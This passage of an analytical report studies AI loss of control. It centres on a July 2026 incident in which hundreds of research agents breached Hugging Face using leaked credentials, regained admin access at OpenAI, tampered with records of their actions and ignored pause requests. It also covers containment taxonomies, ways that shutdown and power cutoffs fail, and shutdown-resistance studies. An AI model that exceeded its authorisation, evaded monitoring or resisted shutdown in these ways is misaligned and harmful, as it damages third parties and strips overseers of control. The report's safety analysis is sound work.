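On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and it shared them on the board. The next day, agents entered the systems that Hugging Face uses to serve its customers. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters of computers in less than 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

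About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. Some acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and probably unauthorised. One agent paused for this reason, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

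The attack had largely subsided before anyone intervened. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and by then all 11 main coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, including two and a half days inside its systems.

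When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its data was affected. It discovered its agents' role only on 20 July, while investigating a different alert, nine days after they had entered Hugging Face's systems.

### The events of 19 July

That alert concerned OpenAI's own research computers. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a cluster that ran the sandboxes. In a separate test on the same day, agents using a different unreleased model found key material that the earlier agents had left in the software store, and used it to regain administrator access there. They then obtained credentials for some of OpenAI's cloud services and changed network settings, which may have exposed part of its internal systems to the internet. OpenAI reports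 no effect on customer data or its products.

These events have had less outside scrutiny than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues investigate only the period up to 13 July, so the account of 19 July is the company's own.

Stopping the agents took several steps. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym completely. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked away the weights, but on 29 July it shut down another version it had missed.

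### What the containment shows

People regained control, and the burden on society was far from extreme, so the incident does not meet the definition. It did disrupt OpenAI's work. The company paused part of the training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI could stop the agents because the models ran on its own computers, but it could not have stopped a copy running elsewhere. The agents also had a narrow aim. At least a fifth of those Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent managed it in small tests. But in the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, never about fooling people. When Hugging Face cut off access, one agent attributed the error to a busy server and waited for the service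 to return. A system trying to stay in operation would probably have reacted differently.

Containment also depended on luck, since nobody knows why so many agents stopped on 12 July. If they had continued, they would have had another day in Hugging Face's systems before the company shut them out.

OpenAI later tested its monitoring software, which reads models' written reasoning, on records of the incident. It says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that models are over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. These results suggest ordinary precautions would have prevented much of the harm. But OpenAI ran the tests knowing what had happened, and a future incident may look different. One of the investigators is less reassured and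 writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this major warning shot "might be the last one we get".

### Sorting losses of control

Two months before the attack, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gave an example of a less severe incident. In it, an agent in a data centre exploits many unknown software flaws. People detect it and end the run, and the developer then stops testing the model or moves the tests somewhere more secure. This is close to what happened in July.

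The example belongs to a taxonomy built on the definition that Bengio and colleagues use. It first separates cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. A response plan can help only with the costly cases, so for the others the aim is to keep them from arising. Gruetzemacher then divides the costly cases by cause:

- **Adversarial:** an AI system deliberately undermines human control. People should respond in steps of increasing severity, and keep each measure in place until they have verified that it is safe to lift it.
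- **Accidental:** control is lost through the way systems are connected or used, for instance when many agents interact too fast for people to follow, or when people come to depend on AI over many years. For the fast cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when share prices plunge.

There are three classes of containment for each.

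| Class | When it is justified | Adversarial case | Accidental case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The harm does not justify significant limits on critical infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
| 1 | The harm justifies significant limits | Disconnecting networks, denying the system computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
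| 2 | The harm justifies widespread emergency shutdowns | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns across several countries at once |

OpenAI's response in July was Class 0. The incident itself is harder to classify as adversarial or accidental. The agents broke rules and tampered with records, as an adversary would, but they became dangerous largely because hundreds of them found one another. Gruetzemacher accepts that the two types can overlap. Responders might therefore have to decide, before they know which type they are facing, whether to use an automatic cut-off that they can reset quickly or a shutdown that they keep in place.

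OpenAI has since adopted something like a circuit breaker. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company eventually wants shutdowns in severe cases to be fully automatic. In an attack as fast as the one in July, a pause after half an hour would still make a difference.

### Containing a system and removing it

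Containment stops an AI system from doing further harm. Gruetzemacher calls the next step threat neutralisation, which means making sure the system cannot start again once people lift the restrictions. If they skip this step, they return to the situation before containment.

Twice in July, OpenAI stopped AI activity that had escaped its control without removing what had caused it or what it had left behind. Rebuilding the software store contained the first problem, but the same kind of agents then went back to the same tests and had a new message board within about a day. Keys left in the store later gave a different model a way back in.

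An adversarial system could be much harder to remove, because it might leave dormant copies on other devices or persuade people to restore its access. Leaving the networks off for good would be certain to contain it, but Gruetzemacher doubts that any society would do this unless the damage was already close to existential. Replacing all the affected computers would be nearly as certain but hugely expensive. A RAND proposal to use other AI systems to hunt the first one is untested, and Gruetzemacher notes that the hunter would probably need as much freedom as its target, so people could then have two systems to control.

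### Why turning off the power may not work

In September 2026, President Trump said of AI systems that we "always have something to stop them" (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). The usual last resort is to cut off the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Brown University and elsewhere, treats this as the last of six steps and concludes that US officials could not lawfully do it fast enough.

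| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company using it | It hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| 4. Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised |
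| 5. Order network companies to disconnect it | Network operators | Many companies must act, and one missed connection is a problem |
| 6. Cut the building off from the grid | Power company, government | Backup power keeps it running, or it uses computers abroad |

In two recent cases, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Officials would also need to know which building to cut off. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so an escaped system could be in many smaller and less visible places. Colgan and colleagues therefore think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on known computers, if the system could not quickly move elsewhere.

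Cutting off a whole region would be more thorough but would do great damage. Shops and pharmacies depend on digital networks for their supplies, and hospitals and water systems need electricity. Gruetzemacher expects a Class 2 shutdown to disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, and would reserve it for when humanity is about to lose control altogether. Circuit breakers are generally unsuitable here because a false alarm could cause a catastrophe.

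Suppose, for illustration, that a national network shutdown costs US$100 billion and has an even chance of stopping an AI system that would otherwise do US$1 trillion of damage. On average, the shutdown is worthwhile only if there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the threat is real. If hospitals and food suppliers are better prepared and the shutdown costs only US$25 billion, that threshold falls to 5 per cent. Preparation therefore reduces the damage from a shutdown and makes it reasonable to act sooner.

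Gruetzemacher suggests allowing each class of containment once the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the containment would do. This would be too late for a harm that grows quickly. Officials should compare the damage a shutdown would do with the damage it could still prevent, even if the incident has done little damage so far.

### Can resilience turn impossible cases into costly ones?

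Gruetzemacher argues that people do not have to outsmart a superintelligent AI system if they build defences on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around. For example, robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed a cryptographic permission built into the hardware. Power stations could keep physical off switches that nobody can override through a network, and require two people to be present for a restart. An AI system would then have to rely on methods that might fail or expose it, such as persuading people.

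This is a good argument about particular routes. Software cannot operate a switch that works only by hand, and whether a case is "impossible" depends partly on what people have built beforehand. Showing that no impossible cases remain is much harder. Gruetzemacher's method starts from a complete list of such cases, and nobody can know that a list is complete. It also assumes that systems secure today would withstand a superintelligent attacker. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the software around it. The underlying mathematics can fail too, as it did with the HAWK signature scheme.

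Gruetzemacher calls these measures politically tractable because they do not require anyone to slow AI development. But they would have little effect if only a few countries adopted them, and it is unclear which organisation could manage the work. The claim that resilience would also deter an AI system from attempting a takeover is more speculative, and applies only to a system that weighs its chances of success. The agents in July spent days pursuing a better score when they could already have had one.

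### The plans from RAND and Apollo Research

Response plans published in 2025 differ from Gruetzemacher's first in what they count as loss of control. RAND's definition covers cases where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". The July incident fits this definition better than the International AI Safety Report's, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly.

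Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, grades cases in *The Loss of Control Playbook* by how severe and persistent they are, from deviation to bounded loss of control to strict loss of control. The playbook's main advice for now is to limit where companies use AI systems, what those systems are able to do there and what they have permission to do. The RAND plan that supplied the definition focuses on whether organisations are ready to respond and can coordinate. Gruetzemacher's plan gives more detail on which infrastructure to shut down.

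That detail would have helped little in July, because Gruetzemacher leaves out detection and verification, the steps that went wrong. Staff saw the message board in May and again in June, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not understand what it meant. RAND's concern with readiness and Apollo's with permissions are more relevant, because someone should have had clear orders to stop the agents, and the agents should have had less access. Gruetzemacher's plan would matter more if a system were already running outside its developer's computers.

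### A source of harm that can work against the repair

An AI system could hide, adapt and resist capture as human criminals do, but it could also run many copies of itself at once, each working faster than the people trying to stop it. The July agents shared discoveries within hours, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run.

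Investigators may also need AI to find out what AI has done. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule this out.

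An AI system can become too useful to switch off. If a hospital or a bank cannot work without it, stopping it harms the people the shutdown is supposed to protect. Developers also have commercial reasons to hesitate. These obstacles can arise even if the AI system has no intention of resisting shutdown.

### Reasons to doubt these scenarios

Many sceptics think that calling AI "rogue" misdescribes ordinary engineering failures. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counts three major incidents in which agents escaped from their sandboxes, but calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. The July incident supports this view, because OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks, turned off safeguards and restarted the tests after a serious warning. Better engineering would have prevented much of what followed. But people have to contain such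 a system whatever they call it, because an agent that breaks into other computers to improve its test score does the same damage as one that does so for a more ambitious purpose.

Some of the laboratory evidence is also disputed. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that AI models had sabotaged a program about to shut them down. Two Google DeepMind researchers then found that the models they tested stopped doing this once the instructions clearly gave the shutdown priority over the task. This suggests the models had been confused about which instruction to follow. Palisade's later experiments found that some models still interfered despite an explicit instruction not to. Neither result shows that models have a general drive to survive, but people would still have to stop a model that resists shutdown to finish a task.

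Large models need a lot of specialised hardware, which people own and can turn off. This is currently one of the best reasons to expect containment to work. Turning off hardware is less effective against smaller models, or against systems that use stolen access to other people's data centres, and it requires knowing which computers to turn off.

The July agents were not very good at working together. They duplicated one another's work, ignored requests to pause and misunderstood how OpenAI was scoring them. A group this disorganised could hardly have taken over a country, but it could still take control of another company's servers in less than a day.

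## Which features make a harm impossible to correct after it first occurs?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face spread their methods, adapted and outpaced detection, but OpenAI could still stop them. A harm can therefore have several alarming features and still be correctable. Seven features are worth testing against real cases: the harm grows by copying, it grows faster than it can be detected, it cannot be recalled, an opponent adapts to the response, it harms the people who must respond, it leaves no region or reserve unaffected, and it causes losses too great to recover from.

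### How each feature gets in the way

A harm that spreads by copying is harder to contain, because any copy that responders miss can start the spread again. But each copy needs a computer to run on. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself to an estimated 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet then. Administrators soon worked out how to stop it, and over the next few days they fixed the security flaws it used and cleaned their machines. They could do this because they controlled the infected computers, but nobody controls every hard drive that holds a copy of LLaMA.

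If a harm grows faster than people can detect it, it is already large when the response begins. How fast is too fast depends on how quickly people can respond. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that better technology and institutions may allow people to respond to faster threats, but may also create such threats. HIV spread unnoticed for decades and has killed more than 40 million people. Societies survived it, and drugs introduced in the 1990s now let most people who start treatment early live about as long as people without HIV.

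People can't repair a harm by removing its source if they have no way to recall that source. This problem can begin before anyone steals or publishes a model. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a government might delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove to rival governments that no copy remained. But something that nobody can recall may do little damage, as with LLaMA's leaked weights once Meta had released a better model.

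An opponent who adapts weakens containment, because each measure works only until the opponent finds a way around it. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, Nagaraj and Lee model a race in which detection has to keep up with attackers' skill. Removing a dangerous permission works against attackers of any skill, unless their new abilities open other routes to catastrophe. Fraudsters have been adapting to banks' controls for decades, yet payments still work, and a new way of robbing customers doesn't stop a bank from refunding those already robbed.

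Harm to the people who must respond can block detection, containment and repair at once. SARS infected many health workers, but hospitals still contained it.

Repair usually starts from something undamaged, such as a backup, a neighbouring hospital or a country that can send help. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of seven kinds of global catastrophe including pandemics and large cyberattacks, found no place on Earth that is resilient against all of them. Australia did best, but even it would need trade and help from other countries. Some things can recover without a reserve, though. The world has only one ozone layer, but it rebuilds itself once the damage stops. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the industrial chemicals that were destroying it, and scientists expect it to return to its 1980 state over most of the world by about 2040.

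A loss that exceeds a victim's capacity to recover is permanent for that victim, but the larger group the victim belongs to may recover. KNP, a 158-year-old British haulage company, collapsed in 2023, three months after a ransomware attack. About 700 people lost their jobs, but other hauliers kept delivering Britain's goods.

Nobody knows how large a loss humanity could recover from. The usual threshold for a global catastrophe is the death of a tenth of the population, which Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) call arbitrary in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*. Some researchers prefer a threshold of a quarter, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. Neither figure is an estimate of the loss beyond which humanity could not recover. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that it is unclear how plausibly nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage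 could cause extinction. Grey and Segerie cite an argument that a collapse without recovery is possible but extremely unlikely.

### The six harms compared

In the table, E marks entries based on events and S marks entries based on scenarios. The pandemic events are natural outbreaks, since no known pandemic has come from an engineered pathogen. The loss-of-control events happened in July 2026, and OpenAI regained control fairly quickly.

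| Feature | Fraud | False content | Cyber intrusion | Engineered pandemic | Stolen or published weights | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth by copying | No: each theft needs a new payment (E) | Yes: people repost it (E) | Sometimes: worms copy themselves (E) | Yes: people infect others (E) | Yes: downloaders share the files (E) | Possible: a system could copy itself (S) |
| Detection slower than growth | Sometimes: many investment-scam victims do not know (E) | Yes: most reposting comes before a correction (E) | Often: breaking in takes hours, detection takes days (E) | Yes: people spread COVID-19 before symptoms (E) | Not in public leaks (E); a secret theft could go unnoticed (S) | Yes: OpenAI learned of the break-in nine days late (E) |
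| No means of recall | Sometimes: nobody can cancel a confirmed cryptocurrency transfer (E) | Yes: private copies survive (E) | Yes for copied data (E) | Yes: nobody can call back a virus (E) | Yes: nobody can find every copy (E) | Not on the developer's computers (E); yes for copies elsewhere (S) |
| Opponent that adapts | Yes: recovery scams target past victims (E) | Sometimes: a new fake could evade old fingerprints (S) | Yes: intruders go after backups (E) | Partly: viruses evolve (E); attackers could strike again (S) | Yes: users can train away safeguards (E) | Yes: agents rebuilt their message board (E) |
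| Damage to responders | No: banks and police keep working (E) | Slight: people trust news less (E) | Sometimes: outages stop the victim's own staff (E) | Yes: health workers fall ill (E) | Only through later use (S) | Partly: agents took over some of OpenAI's machines (E) |
| No unaffected region or reserve | No: most banks and customers are unaffected (E) | No: people have other sources (E) | Sometimes: attackers destroy the backups (E) | Nearly: COVID-19 reached almost every country (E) | Partly: published weights are available everywhere (E) | Possible: copies could run in many countries (S) |
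| Loss beyond the capacity to recover | For some households (E) | For some individuals (E) | For some companies (E); for a country, only in theory (S) | Possible for society (S) | Only through later use (S) | Possible for humanity (S) |

An engineered pandemic has the most features supported by actual events. Across the six harms, most of the entries for growth, detection and recall rest on such events, so there is good evidence that several of these harms can escape containment. But every entry in the bottom row, which covers loss to society as a whole, rests on a scenario. This is partly unavoidable, since a society that had suffered such a loss might not survive to record it. People can therefore agree on nearly every event in the table and still disagree about which harms are single-shot.

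### Is any feature necessary or sufficient?

A harm can be impossible to correct even if it does not involve copying, slow detection or an adapting opponent. A large asteroid does not copy itself or adapt, and astronomers might see it coming years ahead, but humanity might still be unable to recover from the impact. The worm, HIV, LLaMA, fraud, SARS and the ozone layer show that the first six features are not sufficient either. A loss that society cannot recover from is sufficient, but only because it is part of the definition of a single-shot harm, so it does not explain why recovery fails.

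The lack of an adequate reserve comes closest to being necessary for a harm to be impossible to correct. If one region keeps enough people, skills and equipment, it can eventually help rebuild the rest. Permanent disempowerment is an awkward case, because people might have plenty of food and equipment, and the reserve they lacked would be the authority to change course.

Combinations of features are most dangerous when the damage weakens the response. Suppose a harm grows by 10 per cent a day if nobody acts, and responders at full strength remove 15 per cent a day, so the harm shrinks. If more than a third of the responders fall ill or lose their equipment, they remove less than 10 per cent, so the harm grows again and disables more of them. Help from an unaffected region could reverse this. A harm is therefore much worse if it both damages the responders and leaves no reserve than if it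 does only one of these.

Two separate events can combine in the same way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that one catastrophe can disable the defences against the next, so that two together might cause an extinction that neither would have caused alone. Their example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, the collision of two planes on a runway in Tenerife in 1977. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many flights to Tenerife that planes could not use a separate route for taxiing.

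Stauffer and colleagues arrived at a partly similar list by another method. They used a survey of experts about 302 hazards catalogued by two international bodies, found ten that could escalate globally, and looked for what these had in common. Their ten traits include self-propagation, global scope, the ability to bypass established response and recovery, and the erosion of trust and cooperation. This erosion is a form of damage to responders, since healthy people with working equipment can still fail to coordinate. The list omits an adapting opponent, which makes it less useful for fraud, hacking and loss of control.

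### Scenarios and categories

Several entries in the table begin with "sometimes" because each column covers scenarios that have little in common. Khan and Prithula rank whole categories of harm by reversibility, but even "nuclear war" is too broad to classify. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe two such wars. In one, a faulty warning system sets off a nuclear exchange, and the smoke blocks so much sunlight that humanity can't grow food. In the other, a conventional war escalates, and the survivors never rebuild and die in a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided. Stored food would help in the first case, while the survivors in the second would also need the knowledge and tools to rebuild.

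Even the browser-tab test by Waghmare and Sufi could give different results for a plain text box and a more elaborate editor in the same browser. A useful label must therefore specify who suffers the harm, how far it has spread, and which backups and responders are available. Three pairs of scenarios show how much these details can change the label.

A person who reports a fraudulent bank transfer quickly may get the money back, and everyone else goes on paying their bills. But if cloned voices and forged invoices became so common that companies stopped acting on payment instructions and customers started withdrawing their savings, refunds would no longer be enough, because people would have stopped trusting payments in general. Fear can also spread without further fraud. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites the familiar example of a sound bank that fails because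 its customers expect it to.

Even this collapse would probably be recoverable, but recovery would need a government that people still believe, whereas a bank can often reverse the first scenario. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every American bank for a week to stop a run, and within two weeks people had redeposited more than half of the cash they had hoarded.

When ransomware shuts down one hospital, ambulances can go elsewhere and outside specialists can help restore the systems. In a regional blackout, neighbouring hospitals lose power too, and their generators depend on fuel deliveries that may not arrive. Hurricane Maria cut off power to nearly all of Puerto Rico in September 2017, and some customers waited about 11 months to get it back. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the months after the storm, though the blackout did not cause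 all of them. The grid recovered with outside help, but much less help would be available if a cyberattack caused similar damage in many regions at once.

Stealing a weak model and stealing a frontier model are both irreversible, and the thief may use the same method for each. If better models are already free to download, stealing a weak one adds almost nothing to what criminals can do, whereas stealing a frontier model could give the thief abilities that nobody outside the developer has. Barnett also counts a model as dangerous if it can help develop a more harmful one, or if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm. A thief could use such a model in either way, so testing only what it does on the day of the theft would understate the danger.

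### When the harms add up

Society may be able to correct each of a long series of harms and still become less resilient. Suppose it starts with 100 units of resilience, and every month a disruption removes two units and repairs restore one and a half. No single month looks alarming, but after 100 months only 50 units remain. Society could then no longer recover from a shock that takes 60 units to survive, although it could have at the start.

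Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, builds a theory around this difference. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI system, that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that interact and weaken society until a trigger causes its collapse. Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040, after years of manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, unemployment and rights violations. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

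Kasirzadeh accepts that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, but argues that today's societies are far more closely connected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere. Connections do spread damage, though they also carry help. A bigger weakness is that the trigger, an attack that blacks out three continents, would be a catastrophe even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much the accumulated damage contributes. The theory would be easier to assess with a modest trigger, which its definition allows.

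Gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025, does not require a single decisive event. As Jedlička summarises it, AI systems become better than human experts in more and more fields. Companies replace workers and then managers, AI produces most of the culture, and states come to rely on AI administration that citizens can't influence. Institutions slowly stop serving people, and eventually nobody can reverse the process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the economic part step by step, from more capable AI to wide use, lost jobs and people who cannot afford to live. There may be no faulty system to switch off on this path, so much of the work is managing how AI enters the economy and making sure people's needs are met.

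These harms are hard to detect because they can grow without any single event that clearly breaks a rule (*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, 2026), so an incident register would miss them. One alternative is to measure trends. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tracked chatbot conversations that users had rated, looking for signs that the AI might distort someone's view of reality, their value judgements or their actions. All three became more common, especially after May 2025. By that November, about 5 per cent of the conversations showed a mild potential to distort someone's view of reality. The study measured potential harm, not actual harm, and people who rate their conversations may not be typical users.

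Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks both theories leave out most of what societies do. In these theories, feedback loops only make things worse, and citizens slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so a trend may branch, reverse or stop. The ozone agreement is one such correction. But resistance does not always repair the harm, and Jedlička expects that conflict over AI, driven by what people believe is coming, could itself cause some of the worst disruption.

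A critic argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that when AI does the work, people will still own the capital, and can tax AI systems' income and decide what culture to pay for. The critic finds it hard to see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose power unless their AI systems were misaligned and pursued aims their owners did not want. The critic thinks it more likely that a few people will hold nearly all the power. The critic also considers gradual disempowerment less urgent than a sudden takeover, because people will understand a gradual problem better once it begins and can respond then.

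The reply about time is strong only if people notice the problem and still have the means to act. A strike, for example, is a weak threat to a company that no longer needs workers. The critic also describes a scenario that undermines the reply, in which many companies compete to sell AI systems that flatter their users and play down the long-term danger. Warning signs are available, but most people prefer these systems and few want to hear about the danger. Those who object use AI less and lose influence.

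If a small elite keeps control of AI for good, most people lose their say in the future, even though humanity as a whole has not lost control. Sienicki and Sienicki note that any judgement about disempowerment depends partly on which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. They also reject the idea that dependence on AI must lead to disempowerment. A patient who relies on an AI diagnosis can still vote, and a country that relies on AI can still keep people who know how to run things without it.

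### How a harm changes class

The same attack can do permanent damage one year and little the next, for example because the victim now keeps an offline backup. Medicine has also changed the class of some harms. Treatment turned HIV from a fatal infection into one people can live with.

Growing dependence on AI can make a harm harder to correct. Ukraine's engineers could restore power by hand after the 2015 attack, but a power company with no one left who could do this would face a much longer outage. Gruetzemacher calls the extreme version "slow capture", in which people come to depend on AI in critical sectors over several years, lose the skills to do the work themselves and oversee the systems less and less. There may be no particular day when switching the systems off becomes impossible.

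Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rates 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how hard they are to reverse. Four are reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and weak enforcement. Six are difficult to reverse, including society's dependence on AI. The other five are almost impossible to reverse, including the release of dangerous models and continued progress in training methods. These are one researcher's judgements, but the pattern makes sense, because even a government that can change its laws and budgets can't find every copy of a file or make people unlearn a method.

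Better training methods also weaken existing defences. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, about 41 would be enough after five years at the slowest rate, and about three after two years at the fastest. A government that monitors only large data centres might therefore be able to stop such a project now but miss it later.

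An incident can go from correctable to uncorrectable within hours. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which an AI system has escaped its developer's control but people can still shut it down, because it depends on computers they can identify. Once the system has set up copies elsewhere, shutting down those computers may not stop it.

Anyone who assigns a label should therefore record its date and the assumptions behind it, such as that a backup has been tested or that no outside copies exist, and review the label when an assumption changes. Barnett warns that people may not recognise the point of no return when they reach it, and recommends acting early. This advice is sensible where the loss would be enormous, but it could justify almost any restriction at any time, so the consequences of acting on a mistaken warning also matter.

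### What a wrong label costs

If people mislabel a single-shot harm as recoverable, they rely on fixing it after it occurs, when it is too late. They wait for convincing evidence, which may come only from the catastrophe itself. Smaller incidents can make this mistake more likely, because each successful recovery seems to confirm the label even as the reserves needed for recovery shrink.

If people label a recoverable harm single-shot, they may give up a useful technology or skip the small trials that would have revealed its faults. They may also create powers that are hard to remove. Barnett's plan for restraining AI would move all AI chips, except small groups, into monitored data centres and restrict some research, and inspectors might regularly interview researchers about their work. Barnett thinks governments can keep this option open at relatively small cost today. If they used it against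 a danger that turned out to be recoverable, they would have set up extensive surveillance for little benefit and might be reluctant to give it up. Kasirzadeh also lists surveillance among the accumulating harms.

People can also mistake a correct reversibility label for a measure of how bad the harm is. Waghmare and Sufi keep reversibility separate from severity because, they warn, an action can do serious damage before anyone compensates for it.

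Wrongly labelling a harm as impossible to correct can leave it uncorrected, as it did for the British fraud victims who never asked for a refund because they did not know they could.

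## Should harms that cannot be undone be met with prevention, resilience or both?

People who agree that a harm is irreversible can still disagree about how to deal with it. Those who put prevention first think no later response could make up for a single failure. Some of their critics expect smaller failures to teach people how to avoid the large one. Others think prevention can't last, so society should use the time this gives it to prepare.

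### The case for prevention first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that people cannot manage existential risks by trial and error. People learned to cope with dangerous animals, car accidents and epidemics because these dangers recurred and left survivors. No existential disaster has happened, so neither evolution nor culture has taught people how to handle one. Bostrom concluded that people have to foresee existential disasters and pay to prevent them before the first one happens.

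Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this reasoning to superintelligent AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers can study an AI system and correct its faults while it is too weak to escape or overpower them. Their methods then have to work on a system that can do both, and if they fail, nobody can switch it off and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth but can't repair in space. They want governments to agree to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

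### The case for learning from weaker systems

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, replied to Yudkowsky in 2022. He agreed that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but disagreed that researchers can learn little beforehand. He argued that they can run many experiments on weaker systems, see which methods fail, and improve them, as engineers do in other fields.

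OpenAI uses a similar argument to justify iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually more capable models. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2 for months because it feared misuse. By 2025 it had come to see human-level AI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems rather than a single sudden event. On this view, developers learn how to make the next system safe by watching people use the current one, and society adjusts while the stakes are still fairly low.

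Iterative deployment works only if each step is small and developers can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, which they can't do once its weights are public. The public also learns nothing from it about models that a company has not released. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model.

### The case for resilience

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues describe a harm as a chain in which someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and further damage follows. Most plans for advanced AI try to control the development or spread of capabilities, but Bernardi and colleagues recommend also acting later in the chain. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails and steal a weapons maker's secrets.

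- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The company can hide its employees' contact details.
- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train staff to spot such emails and let only a few people open sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after a success. If the company has kept some false documents among the real ones, whoever buys the stolen files cannot rely on them.

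The most extreme remedy on their list for election manipulation is to run the election again, as Romania did.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, describes an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). This is the period between the first clear signs that AI will soon have a dangerous capability and the point when almost anyone can get it. During this period, governments could help power companies strengthen their computer systems, or stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic. Forecasting the capability earlier or modestly delaying its spread would lengthen the buffer.

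Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect people to remain in control of AI and recommend resilience as the central strategy. Many of their proposals, such as early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers, would help whatever AI becomes. Others, such as encouraging open models and competition, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend these too, but cautiously and while staying ready to change course.

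By July 2026 resilience had wide support among AI safety researchers. The 2026 Singapore Consensus made societal resilience a fourth pillar of its research agenda, alongside risk assessment, safe development and control of deployed systems. Its contributors added it because they thought the growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. But they kept the other three pillars. Toner also wants some limits on dangerous capabilities, as do Bernardi and colleagues.

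Part of the dispute is about which measures count as prevention and which as resilience. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which may stop an attack before it begins. Most people would call this prevention, but Bengio and colleagues list it as a resilience measure. The substantive disagreement is about whether to restrict AI itself, and it depends largely on four questions of fact.

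### Do small failures resemble large ones?

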